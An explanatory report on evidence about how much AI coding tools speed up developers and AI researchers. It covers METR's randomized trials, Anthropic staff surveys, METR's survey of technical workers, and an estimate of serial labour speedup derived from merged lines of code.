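The result applies to the tools of early 2025, since developers finished most of the tasks that February and March. Becker and colleagues wrote at the time that more reliable AI might well speed up the same developers on the same projects.

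### The follow-up of late 2025

METR started its follow-up in August 2025, as developers were taking up agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out much of a programming task on their own. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten developers from the earlier trial took part, along with 47 new ones from a wider range of projects, including some smaller and newer ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in total. As before, developers listed their tasks before METR randomly selected which ones permitted AI.

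| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Task speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both later intervals include zero, so the measured times alone do not establish that AI helped. The change from +19 to −18 percent is also weaker evidence of improvement than it appears, because the earlier figure includes six developers who did not return.

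METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that the newer models materially speed up developers. It bases this on conversations with participants and on reasons to think the trial understated the speedup.

### How the follow-up could miss a speedup

Many developers refused to take part because they would have had to do about half of their work without AI. One compared this to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. A participant in the earlier trial had already said afterwards that they would be unlikely to join another study for the same reason. The people who expect the most from AI have the most to lose by giving it up, so the trial probably lost those with the largest speedups, which would make its estimate too low.

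Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers who did join told METR that they had left out tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. This also makes the estimate too low, and a few such tasks can make a large difference. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take 2 hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without. All eleven take 22 hours with AI and 40 hours without it, a saving of 45 percent. METR's equation averages proportional changes without giving long tasks extra weight, so the estimated saving would be about 19 percent. If the developer left out the one task that AI speeds up, the estimated saving would be zero.

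METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Lower pay gave people less reason to accept working without AI, so it probably increased both refusals and withheld tasks, which would also bias the estimate downwards. METR believes that refusals and withheld tasks increased mainly because people expected more from AI, but the pay cut makes it hard to tell how much of the increase came from better tools.

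Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. People are most likely to give up on a task that turns out to be longer than expected, so the average time without AI leaves out some of the slowest cases. This again makes AI look less useful than it is. METR's equation can correct for tasks that developers expected to be long, but not for tasks that took longer than they expected.

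Recorded times are unreliable when developers use several agents at once. A developer often moves on to another task while an agent works, and afterwards has to say how long each task took. The bias could go in either direction, because counting the wait as work makes AI look slower than it was, while leaving out the time lost switching between tasks makes it look faster.

Because of these problems, METR called its estimate a likely lower bound on the true effect. It judged that only a minority of developers and tasks were missing, which limits the bias. But the missing developers include the heaviest users of AI, who are probably the most like staff at an AI company.

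The data METR released give some idea of how much could be missing. AI cut task times by about 6 percent across the whole sample, by about 12 percent on tasks where developers had forecast that it would save at least an hour, and by about 5 percent on the others. For the developer who gained most, the cut was about 25 percent. If half of the potential tasks and developers were missing, and the missing half resembled the upper end of these ranges, the overall cut would be roughly 20 percent, or a speedup of 1.25 times. A much larger speedup is possible only if the missing tasks were unlike those in the trial. Some evidently were, such as those that would have taken 20 hours without AI.

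### Open-source maintenance and AI research

Open-source maintenance and AI research both need experienced people to write code, but AI researchers more often write new code for a single experiment. Becker and colleagues say the slowdown they measured is compatible with large speedups on small new projects and on code that developers do not know well. In this respect, the early trial probably understates how much AI helped researchers at the time. The follow-up does not support this, since the new developers, whose projects included smaller and newer ones, saved less time than the returning developers. But the intervals overlap, and the selection problems could easily explain the difference.

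The trials covered only programming tasks, mostly short ones, and left out reviewing other people's code and discussing how to design it. AI researchers also have to decide which questions to work on and which results to trust, and AI still seems to help less with these judgements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR recently had models design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

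These other activities limit the overall speedup, as Amdahl's law describes. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, as Kwa assumes, and AI does not help with the rest, the returning developers' saving of 18 percent gives an overall speedup of 1 / (0.5 + 0.41), or about 1.1. Even a saving of 38 percent, the most favourable end of their interval, gives only about 1.23.

Greenblatt estimated a serial speedup of about 1.4 for engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic at the start of 2026. This is within the range for returning developers, which extends to a task speedup of 1.6, but above the range for new developers, which stops at about 1.2. The follow-up is poor evidence against his estimate because it probably missed the largest speedups. It is even weaker evidence about the estimate of 10 for November 2026, which concerns much more capable models.

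### Why better tools make such trials harder

The more AI speeds up a task, the more time a developer loses by doing it without AI. If AI halves the time needed for a one-hour task, a developer assigned to work without it loses half an hour. If AI cuts a 20-hour task to 2 hours, the developer loses 18 hours, and few people will risk that. Refusals and withheld tasks therefore become more common as the speedup grows, so a trial of this kind underestimates large speedups more than small ones.

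Becker and colleagues note that developers who use AI for a long time may lose some of their ability to work without it. A trial could then show a growing speedup partly because developers had become slower on their own. The serial labour speedup compares AI-assisted work with unaided work by people working at their usual quality, so this loss of skill would make the trial's figure too high.

### Other ways to measure the effect

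One of the six alternatives METR has proposed is to keep the same design but run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more people follow the rules. This costs more per hour, and a short experiment can include few of the long tasks on which agents may save the most time.

Another option is to assign each developer to work with or without AI for the whole study. Developers could then no longer hold back particular tasks to avoid doing them without AI. But the no-AI group would lose their AI tools completely, so METR expects even more developers to refuse to take part. Such a trial also needs many more people, because it compares different developers, who vary widely in how fast they work.

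Researchers can study records of ordinary work without asking anyone to give up AI. However, people and firms that adopt AI early may differ from the rest, and the records may not show whether the extra output is useful. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted coding tools at different times. Agents increased lines of code by 30 percent, but completed work items rose by at most 12 percent and perhaps not at all. Chen and Stratton attribute the difference to code review, which took longer and led to more revisions.

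Questionnaires are cheaper than trials, and METR has designed one with separate questions about value and speed, but the answers are still subject to the perception gap. METR also tests agents working alone, which requires no participants but does not show how much people gain from using them. For example, Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often program the core of tasks from the projects in the early 2025 trial, although it tended to leave out tests and documentation. Yet in the trial itself, developers who could use the same model on those projects were slower.

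The remaining option is to give everyone the same task, so participants can't choose what to submit. Earlier trials did this and found large effects. In one, developers built a basic web server 56 percent faster with AI. Becker and colleagues object that such a task requires no knowledge of an existing project and probably resembles many examples in the AI's training data. Short tasks like this still allow a comparison with people who have no AI. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) found that product designers and product managers took about 20 percent less time on three tasks with a tool that turns written requests into designs. Together, the three tasks took an average of 46 minutes, far less than most research projects.

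For longer tasks, *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes estimating the time without AI instead of measuring it. For example, an engineer might use AI to build a basic JavaScript interpreter, which by the paper's estimate would take 80 hours by hand. Testing a new model on 50 tasks that each take an hour with AI would cost around $10,000, and perhaps ten times as much with experts in AI research. Any error in the estimated hours carries over directly into the speedup, so if the interpreter would really take 40 hours by hand, the reported speedup is twice the true one.

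*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot of a version of the fixed-task design in which every participant has AI. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Counting only active time avoids having to decide how to treat time spent waiting for an agent.

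The task is also much closer to AI research than open-source maintenance is. But it is a single task with a clear numerical target, and the 1.8 is Fable 5's speedup over Opus 4.6. The speedup over working without AI also depends on how much Opus 4.6 helped, which the pilot did not measure. If Opus 4.6 made the task twice as fast as it is without AI, Fable 5 would make it about 3.6 times as fast.

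## What researchers report about themselves

People who refuse to give up AI for a trial will often still answer a questionnaire about it. Companies can also survey their staff about unreleased models, which outsiders usually cannot test. Between late 2024 and autumn 2026, the gains that researchers at leading AI companies reported rose from about 1.1 to about 12. Their tools improved a great deal over that period, but the rise is a poor measure of the improvement because the polls also covered different people and quantities.

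### Polls from 2024 and 2025

AI 2027, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development, was written by forecasters who polled four researchers from leading AI companies, mostly in November 2024. The forecasters asked how much AI assistance multiplied the pace of algorithmic progress, compared with having no AI newer than 2022. The answers, which applied to the whole company, were mostly around 1.1 to 1.2. A fifth researcher, asked later, put the figure at 2.

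Under Greenblatt's weights, algorithmic progress at 1.1 to 1.2 times the old pace implies a serial labour speedup of about 1.2 to 1.4 times. That conversion is right only if the researchers understood the question, and at least two seemed not to distinguish faster labour from faster progress. The forecasters therefore suspected the answers were too high.

Rethink Priorities' *LLM industry survey* (2025) found that in early 2025, half of the technical workers it surveyed used language models for two hours a week or less. Respondents used them more for searching, explanations and writing than for specialised technical work, and expected to be only modestly less productive without them.

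Anthropic's staff were much heavier users. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who said they used Claude in 59 percent of their work and reported an average productivity gain of 50 percent. They recalled that the gain had been 20 percent a year earlier. The questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, offered bands such as "40-60% more done in the same time", and the highest was anything over 100 percent. Fourteen percent of respondents chose the highest band, so the average depends on the value Anthropic assigned to it. If Anthropic counted these people as gaining 110 percent when they had gained 300 percent, the true average would be about 77 percent.

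"More done" can mean more tasks or more value. Respondents saw this question shortly after one about output volume, which gave lines of code, documents and plots as examples, so many probably had volume in mind. An answer based on volume gives full weight to the quarter or so of Claude-assisted work that respondents would not have done without Claude, even if that work was worth little.

The form first asked for the respondent's name. Anthropic acknowledges that employees who are not anonymous may exaggerate how much the company's product helps them, and that people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to respond. About half of the respondents answered a general post on the company's messaging system. The other half answered direct messages, which went to 207 people, 31 percent of whom replied.

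### Polls in Anthropic's system cards

For each major model, Anthropic publishes a system card describing its tests of the model. Several include staff polls, because Anthropic wants to know whether the model could automate research or greatly speed it up.

For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Anthropic polled 18 technical staff, mostly from its 30 heaviest users of Claude Code. Each tried the model on their own research tasks for more than two hours before estimating their gain. The median estimate was 100 percent (a factor of 2) and the mean was 220 percent (a factor of 3.2). Most said they would rather lose the new model than Claude Code, the program they ran it in. The estimates therefore reflect the tools around the model at least as much as the model.

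In February 2026, Anthropic polled 16 people about Claude Opus 4.6, deliberately including some who were not heavy users. They estimated gains of 30 to 700 percent, or factors of 1.3 to 8, with a median of 100 percent and a mean of 152 percent. Without the single answer of 700 percent, the mean would be about 115 percent. The mean was lower than for the older Opus 4.5. Anthropic attributes this to the earlier polls' focus on heavy users, but each poll had fewer than twenty people, so the difference could also be chance.

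In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a podcast interview that coding models gave a total speedup of perhaps 15 to 20 percent. On Greenblatt's weights, this implies a serial labour speedup of about 1.3 to 1.6, depending on whether Amodei meant algorithmic or overall progress. The whole range is below the factor of 2 that the median staff member reported.

The fourfold figure for Mythos Preview comes from a larger poll in April 2026. Anthropic wrote that it had asked technical staff about their productivity uplift "relative to zero AI assistance", and that the answers varied widely, with a geometric mean "on the order of 4×". According to METR, 130 people took part through Slack. The State of AI, a news site, describes them as research staff. The geometric mean of n answers is the nth root of their product, so very high answers raise it less than they raise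 an ordinary average. Answers of 1.5, 3 and 14 have a geometric mean of about 4 and an ordinary mean of about 6.2.

The system card did not give the question's wording. Anthropic called the result consistent with its own experience but warned in the same passage that uplift "on individual tasks" does not carry over one-for-one to research progress. This suggests that Anthropic understood the figure as something close to a task speedup. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, believed that Anthropic employees who had thought carefully about the serial labour speedup would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4.

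The system card for Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, also includes staff views on Mythos Preview. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that the longer staff survey in the card was about Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.7. Staff thought Mythos Preview would probably manage well-defined week-long tasks within three months, and gave it nearly even odds on ambiguous ones. Most did not expect it to replace an entry-level researcher completely. People can hold these views and still report a large speedup, because a tool can save hours of coding every day without being able to run a project.

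In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was still "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers". That autumn, the reported gains were three times as high as in April. In her November post, Cotra mentions "informal self-reports from Anthropic staff" of an uplift of about 12 from models the company uses internally. She does not say how many people reported this, what they were asked, or whether they meant their coding, all their work or the whole company. She uses the figure to check an estimate she made another way, but with so little detail, it could just as well be a task speedup.

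| Date | People | Quantity | Reported factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly November 2024 | 4 researchers at leading AI companies | Pace of a company's algorithmic progress | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| August 2025 | 132 Anthropic staff | Amount done in the same time | Mean 1.5 |
| November 2025 | 18 Anthropic staff, mostly heavy users | Productivity with Opus 4.5 | Median 2, mean 3.2 |
| February 2026 | 16 Anthropic staff | Productivity with Opus 4.6 | Median 2, mean 2.5 |
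| February to April 2026 | 349 technical workers (METR) | Value of work | Medians from 1.4 to 2 |
| February to April 2026 | The same 349 workers | Speed on tasks | Median 3 |
| April 2026 | About 130 Anthropic staff | Productivity with Mythos Preview | Geometric mean about 4 |
| Autumn 2026 | Unknown number of Anthropic staff | "Uplift" from internal models | About 12 |

### METR's survey of technical workers

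METR designed its survey to measure value separately from speed. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. It found them through GitHub, university and conference directories, the social network X and its own contacts. On average, they had been programming for twelve years and using AI agents for seven months. About 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, so people with unusual views on AI may be overrepresented. METR paid about 70 percent of the participants, an average of $200 each.

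METR asked about value in three ways and about speed in one way. It defined value as whatever the respondent, their team or their leadership would find valuable.

| What METR asked | Nearest quantity, for one person | Median |
|---|---|---|
| How many months last month's value would have taken without AI | Serial labour speedup | Between 1.4 and 2 |
| How many copies of the respondent, without AI, could replace them | Parallel labour speedup | Between 1.4 and 2 |
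| What fraction of the value they would have produced without AI | Uplift in value, once inverted | Between 1.4 and 2 |
| How much longer their tasks would have taken without AI | Uplift on new tasks, if they thought of current tasks | 3 |

The question about months comes closest to measuring a serial labour speedup, although it concerns one person and not an organisation. METR intended the question about fractions to give the same result. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should also say they would have produced half the value in one month. METR was surprised that the answers differed noticeably. Diminishing returns could explain some of the difference, since a second month of work may add less value than the first. People may also find one of the questions harder to answer.

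Respondents gave higher estimates for speed than for value, which fits the theory that people use AI for extra tasks that would take a long time by hand but are worth less. METR had expected a larger gap. Some respondents may have answered every question from the same general impression of how much AI helps them, which would narrow the gap.

METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median respondent recalled a factor of 1.3 for March 2025, reported 2 for March 2026 and expected 2.5 for March 2027. METR notes that 1.3 fits what the developers in its early 2025 trial believed about their own speed. But the trial measured a slowdown for those developers, so the match is only between two sets of beliefs. The survey covered a much wider range of work than the trial, and many respondents may well have gained something in March 2025, but the match is not evidence that they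 did.

#### Consistency checks

METR checked each person's answers for consistency and assigned points for problems such as a tenfold difference between the answers about months and copies, or more experience with AI agents than with language models of any kind. It removed 10 of the original 359 people because they had more than five points. The most common problem was shares of working time that added up to at least 150 percent, followed by a speedup that fell over time.

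The different measures of value correlated moderately with one another. METR considers the answers broadly consistent, but only about a third of respondents had no warning signs. Most of the main results stay the same with a stricter or looser cut-off, but the median for speed changes, so the figure of 3 is less certain than the figures for value.

Consistency is also a weak test of accuracy. A respondent who overestimates how much AI helps will tend to do so in every answer, so the answers will agree with one another. Respondents could also guess that METR was checking for consistency and adjust their answers.

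#### What people would pay

If AI doubles the value of people's work, they should be willing to give up a lot to keep it. The median respondent said they would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. METR considers this broadly consistent with the reported gains, but weak evidence.

One difficulty is that an employee whose output doubles might offer little to keep the tools, because the employer receives most of the extra value. The amount someone offers also depends on how much they need the money. METR had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate salaries from each person's employer and location instead of asking for them. Answers varied widely, and some people offered more than their estimated salary. Nobody had to pay what they offered, so nothing discouraged high answers.

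#### METR's own staff

METR's employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR offers four possible explanations. Its staff know about the perception gap from the early 2025 trial, so they may have corrected their estimates towards the truth, or corrected too far. AI may help less with their tasks, or they may be less free than others to move their time to the tasks where it helps most.

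METR leans weakly towards the view that its staff corrected their estimates towards the truth. The large time savings that METR found in its staff's coding transcripts slightly support this view, because staff who knew that such savings overstate their productivity would naturally give low answers when asked about value. But the transcripts do not show how much of the staff's work AI could not help with, so they cannot rule out the other explanations.

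If METR's staff were right to lower their answers, respondents to the other surveys here probably overestimate their gains because they have not thought about the perception gap. If METR's staff lowered their answers too much, the other surveys' higher figures may be closer to the truth.

#### Seven extreme answers

Seven people answered 10 or more on at least two of the three value questions. METR examined their descriptions of their work and, where possible, the work itself.

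METR could see public results from two of the seven and was confident that both had overstated their gain, or at least that any enormous increase in value was not visible from outside. Two others described AI doing things that METR's staff doubted it could do. One person appeared to have agents completing an impressive amount of useful work, but METR thought this was better described as an increase in speed or quantity than as a tenfold increase in value. The last two had not written enough for METR to judge.

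METR therefore confirmed none of the seven as a tenfold gain in value. It did not check ordinary answers this way, and the highest answers in any survey are the most likely to contain large errors. The check gives reason to distrust reports of tenfold gains from early 2026, but it does not show that the medians are wrong. METR finds the medians plausible, but suspects people might have given lower answers if they had thought for longer.

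### Why self-reports may run high

People asked about their productivity tend to think of the tasks that AI changed most. They remember an afternoon's work that AI finished in ten minutes more easily than a meeting that took as long as ever. A researcher whose coding became ten times faster may therefore report a tenfold speedup overall, even if coding was only half of the job.

Respondents may also consider how long their current tasks would take without AI. METR guesses that Anthropic's staff did this in their surveys. In METR's own survey, the median for value was about half to two thirds of the median for speed. If Anthropic's fourfold figure describes speed and the same ratio applies, the gain in value would be about 1.9 to 2.7. This rough conversion would bring the figure much closer to Greenblatt's estimate of 1.55.

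Self-reports may also overstate the speedup in the first weeks after a model's release, because users notice the work that has become fast and may not yet have run into the work that now holds them up. Soon after Anthropic staff began using Mythos Preview, some claimed that it had made major research contributions on its own. Anthropic investigated and found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had given it. Anthropic looked only into positive claims, so it would not have found contributions that people had underestimated.

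Employees of an AI company may want its product to look useful, and many have a financial stake in the company. But the polls in system cards also help determine whether a model counts as dangerous. For Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's conditions for ruling out a worrying ability to automate research was a median gain below 3. Staff who wanted to avoid extra restrictions on the model had a reason to give low answers, so incentives could bias these polls in either direction.

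Nobody knows how large the total bias is. METR knows of only one study that both surveyed people and measured the same quantity in an experiment, its own early 2025 trial. Other surveys generally report larger gains than experiments do, but most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, so better tools could account for some of the difference.

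### What self-reports can still show

Even if people overestimate their gains, their answers can show who gains more. METR found higher estimates among people who used AI more, had more experience with it or worked at startups. Real differences in gains would likely produce this pattern, but enthusiasts may both use AI more and overrate it more.

Answers can also show change over time. If people overestimate by the same factor every year, dividing one year's answer by another's cancels that factor out. The rise from 1.3 to 2 in METR's survey would then mean that the true figure also grew by about half between March 2025 and March 2026. But the respondents gave both numbers in one sitting, and they may remember the earlier year poorly. METR wants to question the same people again, which would avoid relying on memory and show whether their forecast of 2.5 for March 2027 matches what they report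 then.

The Anthropic polls do not allow such a comparison, because the company changed the sample or the question each time. The February 2026 poll gave a median of 2 and the April poll a geometric mean of 4, but the April poll also asked about a different model and used a group of a different size. These figures do not show that Mythos Preview doubled anyone's productivity, although it was clearly a better model than Opus 4.6.

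Surveys can cover parts of the job that programming trials leave out, such as planning, reading and discussion. They can also reveal problems that don't show up in an average. In Anthropic's 2025 study, most types of task took somewhat less time overall, but some staff spent significantly more time on tasks when they used Claude. They said they had to fix its code or work to understand code they had not written. Others spent longer because Claude helped them persist with tasks they would once have abandoned, so some of the apparent slowdown was a benefit.

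METR is optimistic that well-chosen questions, combined with information on how people spend their time, can be informative despite the biases.

### METR's criticism of Anthropic's survey

A staff survey needs to be more rigorous when a company uses it to show that a model is safe than when the company only wants to learn about productivity. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. The argument, which METR reviewed as an outside assessor, relied partly on a staff survey.

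METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and Anthropic's framing of the questions. It also pointed out that its own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR further objected that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Asking staff whether the model could replace a researcher does not detect such a speedup.

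The system card for Opus 4.6 illustrates several of these problems. Anthropic asked 16 respondents whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Three thought this was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Some of these five had given other answers that seemed to contradict this, so Anthropic contacted all five. Each either had been thinking of an easier standard or became more pessimistic on reflection, and Anthropic reported in its summary that none of the 16 believed the model could replace such a researcher in that time.

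The conversations probably corrected real misunderstandings. But Anthropic describes no similar follow-up with the eleven who had answered no, so the procedure could only lower the count. The sample is also small. Even if the 16 had been a random sample of staff, a result of 0 would be compatible with about 17 percent of all staff holding the view. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic polled 18 people in a similar way. One thought the model was already a replacement, and four gave it even odds of becoming one within three months. Anthropic did not talk to them afterwards this time, but it suspected that the numbers would fall if it did.

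METR recommended a larger sample, different framing, finer answer options, and other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any important field.

### Whom to ask, and what

METR advises companies to define carefully the quantity they are measuring and to ask about value instead of speed. A large sample reduces the effect of chance but does not remove a bias that respondents share, so if everyone answers about the wrong quantity, surveying 130 people instead of 16 does not correct the error.

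METR also suggests asking managers, or staff who study productivity, how much AI speeds up employees at their company. They are more involved in deciding whether spending on AI is worthwhile, and METR thinks they may give less biased answers. A manager can also notice when a team is waiting for a review or a training run, even though each member feels much faster. However, managers may see less of how people spend their hours, and those who have promised results from AI have a reason to report success.

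In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says he would rather have the views of well-informed employees than an unbiased sample of staff. He wants people who understand exactly how the measures of uplift differ and who take an interest in AI forecasting. Asking them would avoid the confusion in the late-2024 poll, where some respondents seemed to mix up labour and progress. But people who follow the debate have usually seen the published estimates, and may repeat them or adjust towards them. METR's staff know the subject well, and it is still unclear whether they corrected their answers by the right amount.

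Greenblatt also wants Anthropic to publish the question, say how long people spent on it, and say so if it does not take the result very seriously. He wants the company's leaders to give their own estimates of a precisely defined quantity, with their reasons. Ideally, an outside organisation would interview employees, managers and leaders, using the same method at every company. The interviewers could then collect details of what people did with AI and adjust for low-value tasks, instead of leaving each respondent to do so mentally.

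METR would shorten its own survey because many participants complained of fatigue. It would also make the question about giving up AI more realistic by taking away some respondents' tools for a month, which would give respondents a reason to name the sum they really needed in compensation. METR also suggests asking employers the same question, because they receive most of the value, and asking employees about other tools. If someone demanded as much to give up their calendar software as to give up AI, a large sum for AI would be weak evidence of how much it speeds up their work.

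## Inferring the speedup from code output

Counts of code output come from a company's records, so they don't depend on what people believe about their own work, as surveys do. Anthropic has published such a count for its engineers, and Kwa used it in July 2026 to argue that coding agents alone had probably given the company's researchers a serial labour speedup of more than 2x.

### The eightfold figure

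Anthropic counts the lines of code that its staff merge into the company's shared codebase. According to Anthropic, lines merged per engineer per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024 and began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it. Output per engineer reached 2.5 times the 2021–2024 level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the merged code, up from a few percent before Claude Code came out in February 2025.

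Anthropic gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025 in one place and as 2024 in another, while Kwa uses 2021 to 2024. Output was flat from 2021 to 2024, so Kwa's baseline gives the same result as 2024 alone.

Lines of code have long been used, and criticised, as a measure of productivity. *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who replaces 2,000 tangled lines with 200 clean ones, which improves the code but looks like a loss when measured in lines. Still, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which is sceptical about the share of code that AI writes, accepts that counts of merged lines have some predictive value. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) found that, for one staff member, lines committed per day correlated moderately with how long the day's tasks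 would have taken by hand. This suggests that line counts give some indication of how much work was done, but not of its value.

### From eight times the code to a speedup of 2.83

Kwa's argument has six premises:

1. A line of code merged in 2026 does as much, and is worth as much, as one merged before 2025.
2. Coding took half of researchers' time before AI.
3. A simple production function gives the value of research from the amounts of code and other work.
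4. Researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research.
5. AI speeds up only coding.
6. The average contributor's output is a fair guide to that of researchers.

The simplest production function is the Cobb-Douglas function, which economists use widely:

research output = code^f × other work^(1−f),

where f is the share of time that coding took before AI, as in Amdahl's law. The elasticity of substitution is 1, so people keep spending the same share of their time on coding however fast it becomes. The amount of other work therefore stays the same while code rises eightfold, and the speedup is 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

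The result depends heavily on f. If coding took 60 percent of researchers' time, the speedup would be about 3.5, and if it took 40 percent, about 2.3. At one third, it would be exactly 2. Kwa keeps f at one half for simplicity but says a more thorough analysis should vary it. Someone who thinks Anthropic's researchers spent less than a third of their time coding would get a speedup below 2 even if they accepted the rest of the simple model.

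### Bottlenecks and substitutes

An elasticity of 1 is only an assumption, so Kwa repeats the calculation for a range of elasticities. Let s be the speedup on coding and ε the elasticity, as before, and let U be the serial labour speedup and M the factor by which code output rises. Then

U = (f × s^(ε−1) + 1 − f)^(1/(ε−1))

M = s^ε × U^(1−ε).

Cunningham derived the first formula for a task that becomes faster. The second follows from how people rearrange their time. Code output is multiplied by both the speedup on coding, s, and the change in coding hours. When people divide their time optimally, coding hours change by a factor of s^(ε−1) / U^(ε−1), and multiplying this by s gives the formula for M.

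Nobody outside Anthropic knows s, but M is 8, so for any elasticity the two equations give both s and U. At an elasticity of 0.5, where code and other work are complements, the coding speedup is about 23.3. A researcher with a 40-hour week used to spend 20 hours on coding and now spends just under 7, because other work has become the scarcer input. At 23.3 times the old output per hour, those 7 hours produce eight times as much code as before. The other 33 hours produce 1.66 times as much non-coding work as before. With this elasticity and equal shares, the combined gain is the harmonic mean of 8 and 1.66, or about 2.75.

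The table gives Kwa's results for several elasticities. For comparison, the last column applies the formula for U to a company that knows only that coding has become eight times faster.

| Elasticity | Coding speedup needed for eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Serial labour speedup if code output is 8 times higher | Serial labour speedup if coding is 8 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
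| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 | 5.7 |

As the elasticity rises from 0.5 to 2, the speedup inferred from code output stays within about 3 percent of 2.83, while the speedup inferred from coding speed doubles. Kwa therefore prefers code output as evidence. When the elasticity is low, people spend less time coding, so coding must have become extremely fast to produce eight times the code, and this frees many hours for other work. When it is high, people spend more time coding, which accounts for part of the eightfold rise, so coding itself has sped up less. But each gain in coding speed then adds more to the overall speedup, because code can substitute for other work.

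These effects cancel almost exactly only because M happens to be close to 8. For elasticities near 1, the change in the logarithm of U is approximately

f × (1 − f) × ((ln M)² / 2 − ln M) × (ε − 1),

which is zero when M is e², or about 7.4. At M = 8, raising the elasticity by 1 raises U by only about 2 percent. If code output rose to 30 times the old level, elasticities between 0.5 and 2 would give speedups from about 3.5 to about 8.5. The method therefore becomes less informative as code output grows, unless someone also measures the elasticity.

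An eightfold rise in code output also implies that the elasticity is above zero. At an elasticity of zero, research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, so researchers who spend their time sensibly would produce only as much code as their other work can use. Even if coding took no time, they could at most double their other work by giving it the whole week, so they could use at most twice as much code. Elasticities just above zero are possible but require implausible coding speeds. Kwa thinks it reasonable that coding has become less than 23 times faster and that contributors still spend more than 17 percent of their time on it. These limits, which are his judgements rather than measurements, imply an elasticity of at least 0.5.

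### Code that matters more and code that matters less

AI probably speeds up simple code, such as a script for a chart, more than code where a mistake could ruin a large experiment. Kwa therefore also models low-stakes and high-stakes code separately. He assumes the two are hard to substitute for each other, with an elasticity of 0.5, and that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. He keeps total coding time at half of the week.

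Suppose researchers used to spend 10 hours each on low-stakes and high-stakes code. For the total number of lines to have risen eightfold, low-stakes code must have become 22.6 times faster to write and high-stakes code 2.8 times faster. They now spend about 5 hours on low-stakes code and 15 on high-stakes code, and produce about 11.8 times as much low-stakes code and 4.2 times as much high-stakes code. The average increase is eightfold, but because each kind is of limited use without the other, the code as a whole is worth only about 6.2 times as much. The square root of 6.2 gives a speedup of 2.49.

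If low-stakes code took between 30 and 90 percent of coding time, Kwa's speedups range from 2.33 to 2.66. Unless the split is equal, the weights in his formula for the value of code do not match how he assumes people divide their time. With the weights he uses for a 90 percent share, researchers without AI would do best to spend only 75 percent of their coding time on low-stakes code. Weights that match the assumed hours give a range of about 2.4 to 2.8, so the correction slightly strengthens his conclusion.

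This argument would fail if the split were more extreme. Suppose that AI speeds up only a quarter of old coding work, by a factor of 29. If people divide their time as before, they produce eight times as much code in total, but at an elasticity of 1 the speedup is only about 1.5. Kwa finds this implausible because people now write very little code by hand, so AI must be speeding up the rest to some extent. He also cites the gains of around 2x that people reported in METR's survey, and Becker and colleagues' finding that some developers did not want to work without AI.

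These replies have some merit, but the developers in METR's early 2025 trial also chose to use AI on tasks where it made them slower. People can hand nearly all their coding to AI and still not save much time on the hardest parts, especially if they have to check the result.

### Wordier code

If AI uses more lines than a person would for the same function, M overstates how much working code people have added. METR's early 2025 trial offers some evidence that it does. For the ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI, the tasks with AI added 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines (95 percent confidence interval). Kwa uses 1.83 as his central estimate, which he calls sketchy. Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves about 4.4 times as much code, and the simplest model then gives a speedup of about 2.1. When he models low-stakes and high-stakes code separately, he gets a speedup of 1.84 to 2.08.

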